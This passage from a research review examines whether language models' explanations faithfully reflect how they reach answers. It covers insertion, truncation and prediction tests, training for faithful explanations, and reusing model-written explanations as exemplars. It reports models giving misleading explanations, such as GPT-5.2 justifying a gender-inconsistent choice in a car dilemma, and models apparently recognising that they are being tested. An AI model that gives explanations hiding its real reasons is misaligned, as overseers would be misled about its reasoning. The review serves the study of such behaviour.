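A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mentioned every influential word and no others. A score of 0 would mean that whether a word was mentioned was unrelated to whether it was influential. An older test uses only the top row, so this model would score 12 out of 20, or 60%. A model could score 100% on that test by copying the whole question into its explanation. Copying would score 0 on the Phi-CCT, because the model would mention influential and irrelevant words equally often.

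The original version of the test measured how far the insertion shifted the probabilities of the labels, rather than just whether the answer changed. Companies don't always reveal those probabilities, but the simpler Phi-CCT doesn't need them. It accounts for 92% of the variation in the original score, so little is lost by using it.

The Phi-CCT also has a weakness, because its score depends on how often insertions change the answer. The model in the table mentions 60% of influential words and 20% of irrelevant ones. If half of all insertions changed its answer, these rates would give a score of 0.41. If only 2% did, the score would be 0.14, because irrelevant words would then make up nearly all the mentions. Rates this low do occur. On a dataset of nonsensical sentences, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. This dependence also means that asking for concise explanations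 raises the score, because short explanations mention fewer irrelevant words.

Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the F-AUROC. They ask the same model for explanations of several lengths, plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of irrelevant words mentioned, and take the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect explanations. The single point from the table (60% against 20%) gives an area of 0.70, no matter how rarely insertions change the answer.

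Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, using 10 examples per prompt and 20,000 insertions for each of three datasets. Within each family, larger models gave more faithful explanations. But they caution that these were ordinary commonsense tasks, in which the real reason for an answer is usually also a convincing one. The result doesn't show how faithful explanations are when a model's real reason is one that people would disapprove of.

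The insertion test's inventors also acknowledged that a new word can shift the model's focus to other parts of the input. Perhaps "greyish" made Qwen give more weight to the sweeping. In that case, the new explanation would be a fair account of the new reasoning but would still fail the test. The test also misses synonyms, because it looks only for the inserted word or its stem.

### Changing the explanation

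When the explanation comes before the answer, researchers can edit it and see what happens. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 explanations for each question, most of them three to six sentences long, and made two main kinds of edit:

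- Truncation: they cut the explanation off after each sentence in turn, starting from nothing, and asked for the answer at each point.
- Inserted mistakes: another model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error. The original model then continued the explanation from there and answered.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The explanation multiplied the two percentages and correctly reached 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6%. That wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

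To score each task, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer matched the original against how much of the original explanation remained, and took the area above the curve. A score of 0 means that the edits never changed the answer. Four of the eight tasks show the range:

| Task | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Truncation score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
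| LogiQA (logic from a civil-service exam) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On AQuA, the model's answers with and without the explanation differed more than 60% of the time. On ARC Easy and two other sets of science questions, they differed less than 10% of the time. A model can depend on its explanation without gaining much accuracy from it. On LogiQA, explanations often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

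Two further edits tested whether something other than the explanation's content was improving accuracy. Rows of dots in place of the explanation didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computation alone wasn't helping. Rewording the explanation left accuracy nearly unchanged, so the choice of words probably didn't carry hidden information.

A low score does not prove that the explanation is unfaithful. Suppose we delete the explanation about Ruth and the model still answers Nadia. The model may have chosen Nadia by her position, without using the explanation. Or it may be able to link the two sentences internally, in which case the explanation describes exactly what the model did, but the model didn't need to write it down. The test can't distinguish these cases, because the answer stays the same after every cut in both.

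Lanham and colleagues' results fit the view that the explanations were unnecessary at least as well as the view that they were dishonest. On seven of the eight tasks, the explanation changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, the explanation mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. These are the cases in which a model has least need to write out its reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank also argue that if a model can answer without the explanation, the test can't show whether it relies on the explanation or on the question. This ambiguity will matter more as models become able to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

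An unchanged answer after an inserted mistake is ambiguous for another reason. The model continues the explanation after the mistake, so it can correct the error.

A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. When the answer in every exemplar is "(A)" and this leads a model to argue for (A), its answer may depend entirely on that argument. Truncating the argument would change the answer, so the explanation would pass, although it never mentions the pattern that led the model to (A). Siegel and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, which means that the answer depends on the explanation, from explanatory faithfulness, which means that the explanation describes the reasons for the answer. In predict-then-explain, the explanation can't have caused the answer, but it may still describe the reasons correctly.

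A variant in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) edits the explanation until it supports a different label, then gives it to the model in a separate session. If the model adopts the new label, the original explanation counts as faithful. A model that follows any explanation it is given would score well on this test, which matters if developers use such scores to choose exemplars (see "Reusing model-written explanations as examples in a prompt").

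### Predicting what the model will do

Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how far explanations help an observer to predict a model's other answers:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find a real record in the same dataset that differs in one or two features, such as the patient's age.
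3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first question, its answer and the new question, and predicts how the first model will answer the new question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new question, and the researchers score both predictions.

The normalized simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

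$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. A negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas. The gains, averaged over five predictors, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and all were statistically significant. The last column of the table below shows the share of cases in which the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

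| Model | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Gain | Misled every predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

One of GPT-5.2's misleading explanations concerned a self-driving car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that it should not actively intervene when the numbers are equal. Despite this principle, it chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations were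 worse than having none, with a gain of −30.4%.

Most of the misleading explanations probably weren't attempts at concealment, though such cases look like it. On the income questions, explanations failed more often when the person's education or occupation changed, but no more often when their sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly struggle to put the most relevant considerations into words.

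Some of the shortfall arises because models answer inconsistently, which limits how predictable they are. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions many times and estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach a gain of only 77.8% for Qwen3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were about 35% for both, so inconsistency doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

Mayne and colleagues tested how much of the gain comes from information the model has about itself, since a sensible explanation from any source might help the predictor. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in all five model families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The advantage of a model's own explanations is statistically clear, and it held even when the other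 model was stronger, but it is small: 88% to 95% of the gain remained after the replacement. Most of the information these explanations give a predictor is therefore something an outsider could also have worked out from the question and the answer.

The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. It was about 23% with the two strongest predictors, which were more accurate to begin with, and 33% to 36% with the other three. Without explanations, the predictors greatly overestimated how often the answer would change, and explanations roughly halved this error. Part of the gain may therefore come from correcting this bias.

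A model can also be asked to predict what would change its own answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models classify film reviews and pairs of sentences, then edit each text as little as possible so that their answer would change. An edit counts as faithful if the model changes its answer when given the new text. Larger models succeeded much more often. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

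When the models had to name the evidence for their answer and then edit that evidence, the edits became smaller and more closely matched the passages that people had marked as important, but they changed the answer less often. A developer who judged the explanations by their resemblance to human ones would have picked the prompt that produced less faithful explanations.

It isn't clear how much self-knowledge this test requires. Rewriting "boring" as "thrilling" would change the answer of almost any competent classifier, so larger models may simply be better at writing a text with the opposite label. Comparing their edits with another model's, as Mayne and colleagues did for explanations, would help to separate this writing ability from self-knowledge.

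### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

Tests give conflicting results on whether larger models are more faithful. Siegel et al. and Kalyvas et al. found that they are, Lanham et al. found mostly the opposite, and Mayne et al. found that faithfulness improved with size in the smaller open models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. Some of this conflict disappears once we separate two properties, because a larger model may depend less on its written explanation and still describe its reasons better.

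Parcalabescu and Frank think the problem is more fundamental. They ran eight existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows, for five of the tests, the percentage of e-SNLI explanations that counted as faithful.

| What the test changes | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts a word into the question | 65 | 60 | 58 |
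| Suggests an answer | 1 | 47 | 100 |
| Truncates the explanation | 53 | 32 | 0 |
| Inserts a mistake into the explanation | 58 | 26 | 0 |
| Rewords the explanation | 47 | 59 | 100 |

GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, kept the same answer after almost every change the researchers made. It therefore got full marks on tests where a faithful model should ignore the change, and no marks on tests where it should respond. Because the model rarely changed its answer in either case, these scores are not much evidence about its explanations.

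Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, rather than faithfulness. None of the tests examines the computation inside the model. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce answers and explanations by separate internal routes that happen to agree.

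Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, comes a little closer to examining the model's inner workings. It masks random sets of input words to estimate how much each word contributes to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and compares the two sets of estimates. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the same words influence both. For the question about Nadia, it would be low if the answer depended on word order but the explanation depended on the professions. They concede that CC-SHAP still measures self-consistency. It also rests on the unproven assumption that a faithful explanation must draw on the input in the same proportions as the answer.

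In their position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues raise further objections to any test that edits the input. The same prompt can give different answers on different runs, so one changed answer doesn't prove that the edit caused it. Asking for an explanation can also alter the decision. Models sometimes answer from stored knowledge and ignore the text, so they may still assign a sentiment after every emotional word has been removed. Artificial text may also contain patterns that a model can exploit. They would rather ask whether explanations help people make better decisions and act on them. But they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs some test of faithfulness.

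Several of these objections have partial answers. Siegel and colleagues always took the model's most probable output, which removes most of the variation between runs. Mayne and colleagues measured that variation and used real records instead of artificial text. The underlying objection about internal computation still stands. A test on outputs can show that an explanation is misleading, as in the car example, but an explanation that passes may still not describe how the model reached its answer.

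Mayne and colleagues criticize the older tests for a different reason. Tests like Turpin and colleagues' only work when a planted bias changes the model's answers, which happens less often with better models. If a hint changes only three answers in a thousand, the score is based on three explanations. That is too few to measure faithfulness, although the explanations may be no more faithful than before. Mayne and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted that it had no viable evaluation dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning. Mayne and colleagues' own measure doesn't depend on failures, because any model should answer differently about patients who differ in relevant ways.

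That is a good reason to prefer prediction tests for strong models, but only for measuring average faithfulness in ordinary use. A developer worried about rare, deliberate deception gets little reassurance from an average. Mayne and colleagues make the same point, and add that models in their study occasionally showed signs of recognising that they were being tested.

### Training models to explain faithfully

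Training a model to explain its answers faithfully is hard because there is no fixed set of correct explanations to train on, since whether an explanation is faithful depends on the particular model that wrote it. Two groups instead derived the training signal from the model's own behaviour.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, replaced each word of a text in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the model's answer fell. The word whose replacement lowered the probability most became a one-word explanation. They then trained two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to give such explanations in one of three styles: naming the word, blanking it out, or replacing it so that the answer would change. They counted an explanation as faithful if making the corresponding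 edit changed the answer.

On sentiment, the larger model's share of faithful explanations rose from 14.0% to 25.5% when it named the word and from 30.3% to 59.5% when it replaced the word. Training on the correct labels instead of explanations brought little or no improvement. Training in one style of explanation often improved the others, but only naming words improved consistently on new tasks. These are modest results for very simple explanations. The constructed explanations were also imperfect, and changed the answer in fewer than half of the sentiment examples.

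Cheah and colleagues trained a model's free-text explanations by reinforcement learning, which favours responses that earn a reward. They changed each question by inserting a random word or adding an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is B". An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that changed the model's answer or left out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. For example, someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report is probably being helpful, but someone who does so "secretly" may want to take the credit. If adding "secretly" changed the model's answer, the explanation would have to mention the word to earn the reward.

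Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B were trained on two datasets, then tested on held-out questions, on two new datasets, and on the kind of insertion left out of their training. Each cell gives the Phi-CCT before and after training.

| Model and training insertions | Held-out questions | New datasets | Other kind of insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 | 0.04 → 0.06 |
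| Llama, opinions | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0.05 → 0.18 |
| Qwen3, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
| Qwen3, opinions | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 | 0.21 → 0.21 |

The best held-out score rose from near zero to 0.664. Training on opinions carried over to new datasets, strongly for Qwen3, but training on random words hardly did. Transfer between opinions and random words was weak at best. The one clear case was Llama's 0.178, which the paper's text attributes to training on random words but its table lists under training on opinions. A model that has learned to disclose a teacher's opinion may therefore not disclose other influences on its answers.

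Cheah and colleagues also trained models to identify whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this on familiar kinds of question, but their explanations still didn't mention the influence, so detecting an influence and disclosing it appear to be separate skills.

The scores need careful interpretation. Half of the insertions in the test sets were influential, and the same behaviour scores higher on a balanced set like this than in Siegel and colleagues' tests, where random words rarely changed the answer. Training also made explanations shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, which reduces the risk of a wrong mention but gives the reader less information. Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions were influential before training and didn't update these labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may have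 come from the model's answers changing to match the old labels, rather than from its explanations describing more accurately what influenced the answers.

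## Reusing model-written explanations as examples in a prompt

Developers often have questions with known answers but no explanations to go with them. A model can write the explanations, and the developer can put them in a few-shot prompt for the same model or a different one. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Have a model solve each labelled question several times, explaining before it answers.
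2. Keep only the explanations that end in the right answer (the correctness filter).
3. For each new question, choose a few of the remaining examples, either at random or by similarity to the question, and use them as exemplars.

Agarwal, Singh and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2024 as reinforced in-context learning, while studying "many-shot" prompts, which contain far more exemplars than usual. According to *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), reinforced in-context learning beat ordinary exemplars over a wide range of prompt sizes. That paper uses a variant that needs less compute, because its answer-conditioned explanations take only one attempt per question.

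Showing the model the answer before it writes an explanation changes which questions end up in the prompt. Explanations written without the answer pass the filter only on questions the model can solve at least some of the time. Explanations written with the answer also cover questions it always gets wrong, but nothing tests whether their reasoning would have led to the answer.

Adding more examples doesn't reliably help. *From Few to Many* (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks that were difficult for earlier models. Prompts with all 75 labelled examples generally did worse than reinforced in-context learning. BRIDGE, which repeatedly chose a good subset of examples and used it to generate new explanations, beat reinforced in-context learning by more than 7%.

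### Whose explanations to use

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues compared explanations from different sources in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B on ECQA, e-SNLI, GSM8K and three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The BIG-Bench Hard tasks were picking the sarcastic sentence from a pair, evaluating Boolean expressions such as "not True and True", and judging what caused an event in a story.

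Each prompt contained six exemplars, chosen from questions the model had answered incorrectly without exemplars. The explanations, all answer-conditioned, came from people (for ECQA and e-SNLI), from GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini, or from the model under test. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models and five runs.

| Task | Bare exemplars | No exemplars, reasoning first | Own explanations | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
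|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI | 72.4 | 59.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| Sarcasm | 58.7 | 75.2 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Boolean expressions | 67.1 | 80.6 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causes | 61.9 | 64.8 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| GSM8K | 72.4 | 80.9 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 |

GPT-4o-mini's explanations raised average accuracy from 68.6% with bare exemplars to 77.0%. Almost 90% of that gain comes from two tasks, sarcasm and Boolean expressions. On both, the models also did far better when they reasoned first without exemplars than when they had bare exemplars. Much of the benefit therefore comes from getting the model to reason, and GPT-4o-mini's explanations add another 5 to 9 points. On GSM8K, an instruction to reason beat every kind of exemplar, similar to the null result for exemplars in mathematics (see "Measuring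 whether explanations in the prompt raise accuracy"). On ECQA and e-SNLI, the best explanations beat bare exemplars by less than one point, well within the noise for datasets of 310 and 168 questions.

The comparison that makes a model's own explanations look like the worst choice is confounded, because the prompts also differed in their instructions. The model had to answer first and then explain in three steps when the exemplars used its own explanations, but had to explain first when they used human or outside ones. In the paper's sample outputs, Llama 3.3 70B answered an ECQA question first, whereas Llama 3.1 8B ignored the instruction on a Boolean expression and explained first. If these outputs are typical, they would explain why self-explanations did nearly as well as the others on Boolean expressions but no better than exemplars without explanations on sarcasm. The difference may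 then come from the order of explanation and answer rather than from who wrote the explanations.

The human advantage on e-SNLI has a similar problem. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that human explanations are better for tasks that depend on fine distinctions of meaning. But they told GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini not to hint at the label in their e-SNLI explanations, which made those explanations poor demonstrations of how to reach the label. Human explanations for that dataset nearly always give it away.

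*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found the opposite for self-explanations. A model's own step-by-step solutions worked better as examples than the dataset's solutions or those from a stronger model, even when some of the model's own solutions ended in wrong answers. The paper's explanation is that a model can more easily use text that resembles its own output. The advantage was smaller for Qwen3 14B than for Qwen3 8B.

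The two results may be compatible. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* used solutions the model had worked out itself, while Dhaini and colleagues used the model's justifications for answers it was given to questions it had got wrong. A model's solutions to problems it can solve may be better examples than its attempts to justify answers it didn't find.

Newer models don't reliably improve even when the examples in the prompt are their own correct solutions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, sampled five attempts at each training question and put three randomly chosen successful attempts in each prompt. The table shows scores first without these examples, using a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and then with them.

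| Task | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.2 → 79.8 | 67.7 → 77.9 | 87.5 → 68.1 |
| HotpotQA | 38.0 → 37.6 | 33.8 → 32.6 | 23.1 → 27.1 |
| Finding a name in a list | 31.3 → 46.1 | 79.3 → 80.5 | 62.0 → 49.5 |
| Following detailed instructions | 32.4 → 30.5 | 39.8 → 34.6 | 28.5 → 26.5 |
| Multi-step tasks in simulated apps | 21.6 → 23.1 | 25.2 → 26.7 | 26.4 → 28.5 |

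Some of the gains may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Gemma 4 often failed to put its mathematical answers in the required box, and Ministral 3 tended to give long answers on HotpotQA, which is scored by exact match. Exemplars could have corrected both problems by showing the expected format.

Ministral 3's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 26.5% even when the examples were chosen by similarity, from questions it had not solved on every attempt. Zhang and colleagues suspect that long worked solutions take up too much of the prompt.

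### Selecting explanations by measured faithfulness

Dhaini and colleagues also tested whether faithful self-explanations make better examples. They scored the explanations with two metrics. The first averages three tests, such as whether the model indicates that it lacks information after the keywords it named are removed. The second is the test that edits the explanation to support a different answer (see "Testing whether explanations reflect how the answer was reached"). They then built prompts from either the six highest-scoring or the six lowest-scoring explanations. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with choosing explanations at random.

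| Explanations chosen | Average of the five other tasks | GSM8K | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most faithful by the three tests | −0.3 | +7.3 | +1.0 |
| Most faithful by the editing test | +1.1 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Least faithful by the three tests | −3.2 | −4.8 | −3.5 |
| Least faithful by the editing test | +2.8 | −38.3 | −4.1 |

Outside GSM8K, the explanations that did worst on the editing test made better exemplars than those that did best. These results don't support what the overall averages suggest, which is that faithful explanations help a little and unfaithful ones do harm.

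Single models also account for some of the largest changes. The 7.3-point gain on GSM8K comes from Llama 3.3 70B, which rose from 55.2% to 90.2%. But this model scored 88.4% on the same selected exemplars with the explanations removed, so most of its recovery didn't depend on faithful explanations. Most of the 3.2-point loss comes from Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, where accuracy fell from 78.0% to 23.0%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

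The drop on GSM8K is more informative because all four models lost at least 28 points. Replacing the self-explanations with GPT-4o-mini's explanations for the same questions raised average accuracy from 30.7% to 76.6%. Bad self-explanations, perhaps together with the instruction to answer first, can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, and the editing test did identify them on this dataset.

The two metrics also gave conflicting results for 50.4% of the explanations. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on a single metric to filter explanations.

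A more basic reason to expect little from selecting explanations by faithfulness is that the prompted model receives only their text. The same sentence about Ruth and Nadia can be faithful when one model writes it and unfaithful when another does, but it has the same effect as an exemplar. Faithfulness can matter to an exemplar only if it goes along with something visible in the text, such as a clearer or more general method.

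### Removing and swapping the explanations

Dhaini and colleagues tested whether the content of an explanation matters by keeping the exemplars' questions and answers fixed and changing only the explanations. They took the exemplars that scored highest on the three faithfulness tests and either removed the explanations or replaced each one with an explanation from another question in the same dataset. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini's explanations, in percent. The last column comes from subtracting the reported losses.

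| Task | No explanations | Matching explanations | Swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 80.4 | 77.0 | 64.6 |
| e-SNLI | 73.7 | 74.3 | 58.1 |
| Sarcasm | 61.4 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Boolean expressions | 73.2 | 92.6 | 74.5 |
| Causes | 62.6 | 62.6 | 54.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.5 | 70.4 | 68.1 |

Matching explanations clearly helped on only two tasks, apparently for different reasons. On sarcasm, swapped explanations kept most of the gain, so it was enough to show the model that it should discuss the sentences before choosing. On Boolean expressions, swapping removed nearly all of the gain. On ECQA and e-SNLI, matching explanations did about as well as none or slightly worse, but swapped ones lowered scores by 12 to 16 points. A developer who ran only the swap test on ECQA would conclude that good explanations helped, even though the model did better without any.

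Swapping can also make an explanation contradict the answer, not just make it irrelevant. In one of the paper's Boolean prompts, an explanation concludes that "the entire expression" is true, but the exemplar then gives the answer as false. Seeing answers that don't follow from their explanations could lower the model's accuracy even if it learned nothing from the original explanations.

Explanations from a different dataset avoid some of these direct contradictions. In one prompt, for example, Boolean expressions came with explanations of why a sentence was sarcastic. Using explanations from a different dataset lowered accuracy on every task, by 7.5 points on average. Swapping explanations within a dataset lowered accuracy by 10.2 points for GPT-4o-mini's explanations, 6.4 for o3-mini's, 5.2 for human ones and 3.8 for self-explanations. The models still answered many questions correctly,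 so they were not simply copying the exemplars' reasoning.

Dhaini and colleagues also tried the models' original explanations, which argued for their wrong answers. Replacing these with answer-conditioned explanations raised accuracy by 17.7 points on Boolean expressions, but by an average of only 1.5 points on the other four tasks. On ECQA, the replacement lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

### Testing explanations on similar problems

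To catch flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, propose a stricter filter called ECI2D, which works as follows:

1. A model writes an explanation for a training question, together with a Python program that follows the same steps.
2. If the answer is right, a search by similarity and a further model check find three training questions with the same logical structure.
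3. A model puts the numbers from each of these questions into the program, without changing its formula.
4. The exemplar stays in the pool only if the program solves all three. The rule is slightly looser for reading questions, where the wording of a right answer can vary.

In one of their problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The program computes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18. In a similar problem, a farm produces 40 gallons of milk, the family uses 5, the calves get 10, and the rest sells for $3 a gallon. The same formula correctly gives (40 − 5 − 10) × 3 = 75. If an explanation had instead added the price to the number of eggs, 16 + 2 = 18, the correctness filter would still keep it. But its formula gives 40 + 3 = 43 for the farm, so ECI2D would reject it.

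The table gives the main results for Llama 3 8B. GSM-Symbolic P2 contains problems like those in GSM8K but with two extra clauses. DROP contains questions about passages, and the ones used here involve counting, sorting or time. The date questions come from BIG-Bench Hard. DROP scores are F1, and the others are accuracies in percent.

| Exemplars | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic P2 | DROP | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
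| None, reasoning first | 72.0 | 29.8 | 74.9 | 70.8 |
| Written by people | 79.0 | 32.0 | 76.5 | 73.2 |
| Self-generated, correctness filter | 81.9 | 36.9 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| The same, with programs added | 73.4 | 36.8 | 78.0 | 57.6 |
| ECI2D | 82.1 | 37.7 | 80.9 | 62.8 |

ECI2D kept 52% of the mathematical training questions, while the correctness filter kept 86%. For DROP, ECI2D kept 27% of the questions and the correctness filter kept 63%. Ye, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ECI2D's lead of 0.2 points on GSM8K is no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

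Self-generated exemplars beat human ones on GSM8K, but this may be because there were more examples to choose from. The human exemplars were a fixed set, while a search chose the self-generated ones to suit each question from a pool of 6,427. When Ye, Liu and colleagues randomly cut the pool to 3,913, the size of ECI2D's pool, accuracy fell to 79.2%, level with the human exemplars. The original result therefore doesn't show that the model writes better explanations.

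With pools of equal size, ECI2D scores higher than the correctness filter by 3.0 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on DROP. This is good evidence that ECI2D selects better exemplars, but not necessarily better explanations. A question can pass ECI2D only if the training set contains others like it, so ECI2D may select more questions of common types, which are also likely to appear in the test set. To separate the two effects, researchers could keep ECI2D's questions and replace their explanations with others that passed only the correctness filter.

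Part of ECI2D's advantage also comes from showing programs in the prompt. With Qwen2.5 7B on GSM-Symbolic P2, ECI2D beat ordinary self-generated exemplars by 7.2 points, while adding programs without the stricter filter gained 4.0. But on GSM8K, adding programs without the filter lowered accuracy for both models.

#### Why self-generated exemplars failed on date questions

On date questions, self-generated exemplars scored almost 20 points below human-written ones, but the two sets differed in subject matter as well as author. The human-written exemplars were themselves date questions, while the self-generated ones came from DROP, whose passages often concern historical events. The gap is therefore not clear evidence for Ye, Liu and colleagues' argument that unreliable explanations misguide the model.

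Domain mismatch could explain several of the results. On DROP itself, Llama 3's self-generated exemplars trailed the human ones by only 1.5 points. On date questions, ECI2D's exemplars did worse than no exemplars (62.8% against 70.8%), although they had passed the stricter filter. The paper also mentions this mismatch as a reason human exemplars stayed ahead.

Domain mismatch isn't the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 7B scored 75.6% on the date questions with exemplars from DROP, about the same as with none. On DROP, it scored 6.5 points lower with self-generated exemplars than with human ones, even though the domain matched. The filter also recovered some of Llama 3's loss, possibly because it removed bad explanations, or because it kept the DROP questions with explicit calculations, which are closer to date arithmetic. The obvious test would be to use self-generated exemplars made from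 date questions, but the paper doesn't include them.

#### What transfer to other problems shows

Ye, Liu and colleagues present ECI2D as a way to find faithful explanations. They point out that a correctness filter can't distinguish an explanation that led to the answer from one made up afterwards. An intervention could, because replacing the explanation should change the answer only if the answer depends on it.

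This reasoning is sound, but ECI2D runs a program instead of intervening on the model that gave the answer, and the program returns the same result however the model reached its answer. For the question about Nadia, a program that finds the student and returns whoever hangs out with them would solve every similar question, so it would pass even if the model had chosen Nadia because of her position in the passage.

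Ye, Liu and colleagues concede that transfer is "necessary but not sufficient" for faithfulness, but even its necessity depends on an unusual definition. Their formal argument treats an explanation as a procedure and counts it as faithful only if it gives the right answer to every problem of the same kind. By the usual definition, a model that says it added 16 and 2 has given a faithful explanation if it really did add them. ECI2D would rightly reject that explanation because it is a bad example.

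So the filter tests whether a method generalises, which is arguably the more useful property in an exemplar. Three annotators checked 500 of the GSM8K exemplars it kept and found no faulty reasoning. But a stricter filter can lower accuracy. When each program had to solve five similar problems instead of three, Qwen2.5's pool shrank from 4,239 exemplars to 2,417, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 91.7% to 87.8%. Ye, Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to a loss of variety.

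### Choosing a source, a filter and a control

For classification tasks, explanations from an outside model are a sensible first choice. A developer can generate them once and reuse them with any model, and those from the cheaper GPT-4o-mini worked as well overall as those from o3-mini. If the prompted model can often solve the problems itself, its own correct solutions are worth comparing with the outside model's explanations. The example questions should come from the task itself, whichever model writes the explanations.

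A correctness filter is easy to apply once the answers are known. Testing each explanation on similar problems makes the most sense when the answer is computable and the training set is large enough to contain close matches. ECI2D can also handle commonsense questions by having a model fill in the steps that need world knowledge. With Qwen2.5 7B, this approach reached 82.6% accuracy on a commonsense test, compared with 80.3% for the correctness filter. Current faithfulness scores are too inconsistent to use as a general filter.

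Whichever explanations the developer chooses, three other prompts will show whether they are worth including:

- No exemplars, with an instruction to reason first. If this does as well, the exemplars are unnecessary.
- The same exemplars without explanations, but with the same instruction to reason first. If this does as well, the examples help but their explanations don't.
- The same exemplars with explanations swapped only between questions that have the same answer, which avoids most contradictions. If this does as well, the explanations help by showing a format, and filtering them for quality is wasted effort.

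## Training smaller models on generated explanations

Explanations in a prompt add computation to every question, and only a strong enough model can use them. In distillation, a large teacher model generates the explanations once to train a smaller student model, which then runs without the teacher.

### From the teacher's prompt to the student

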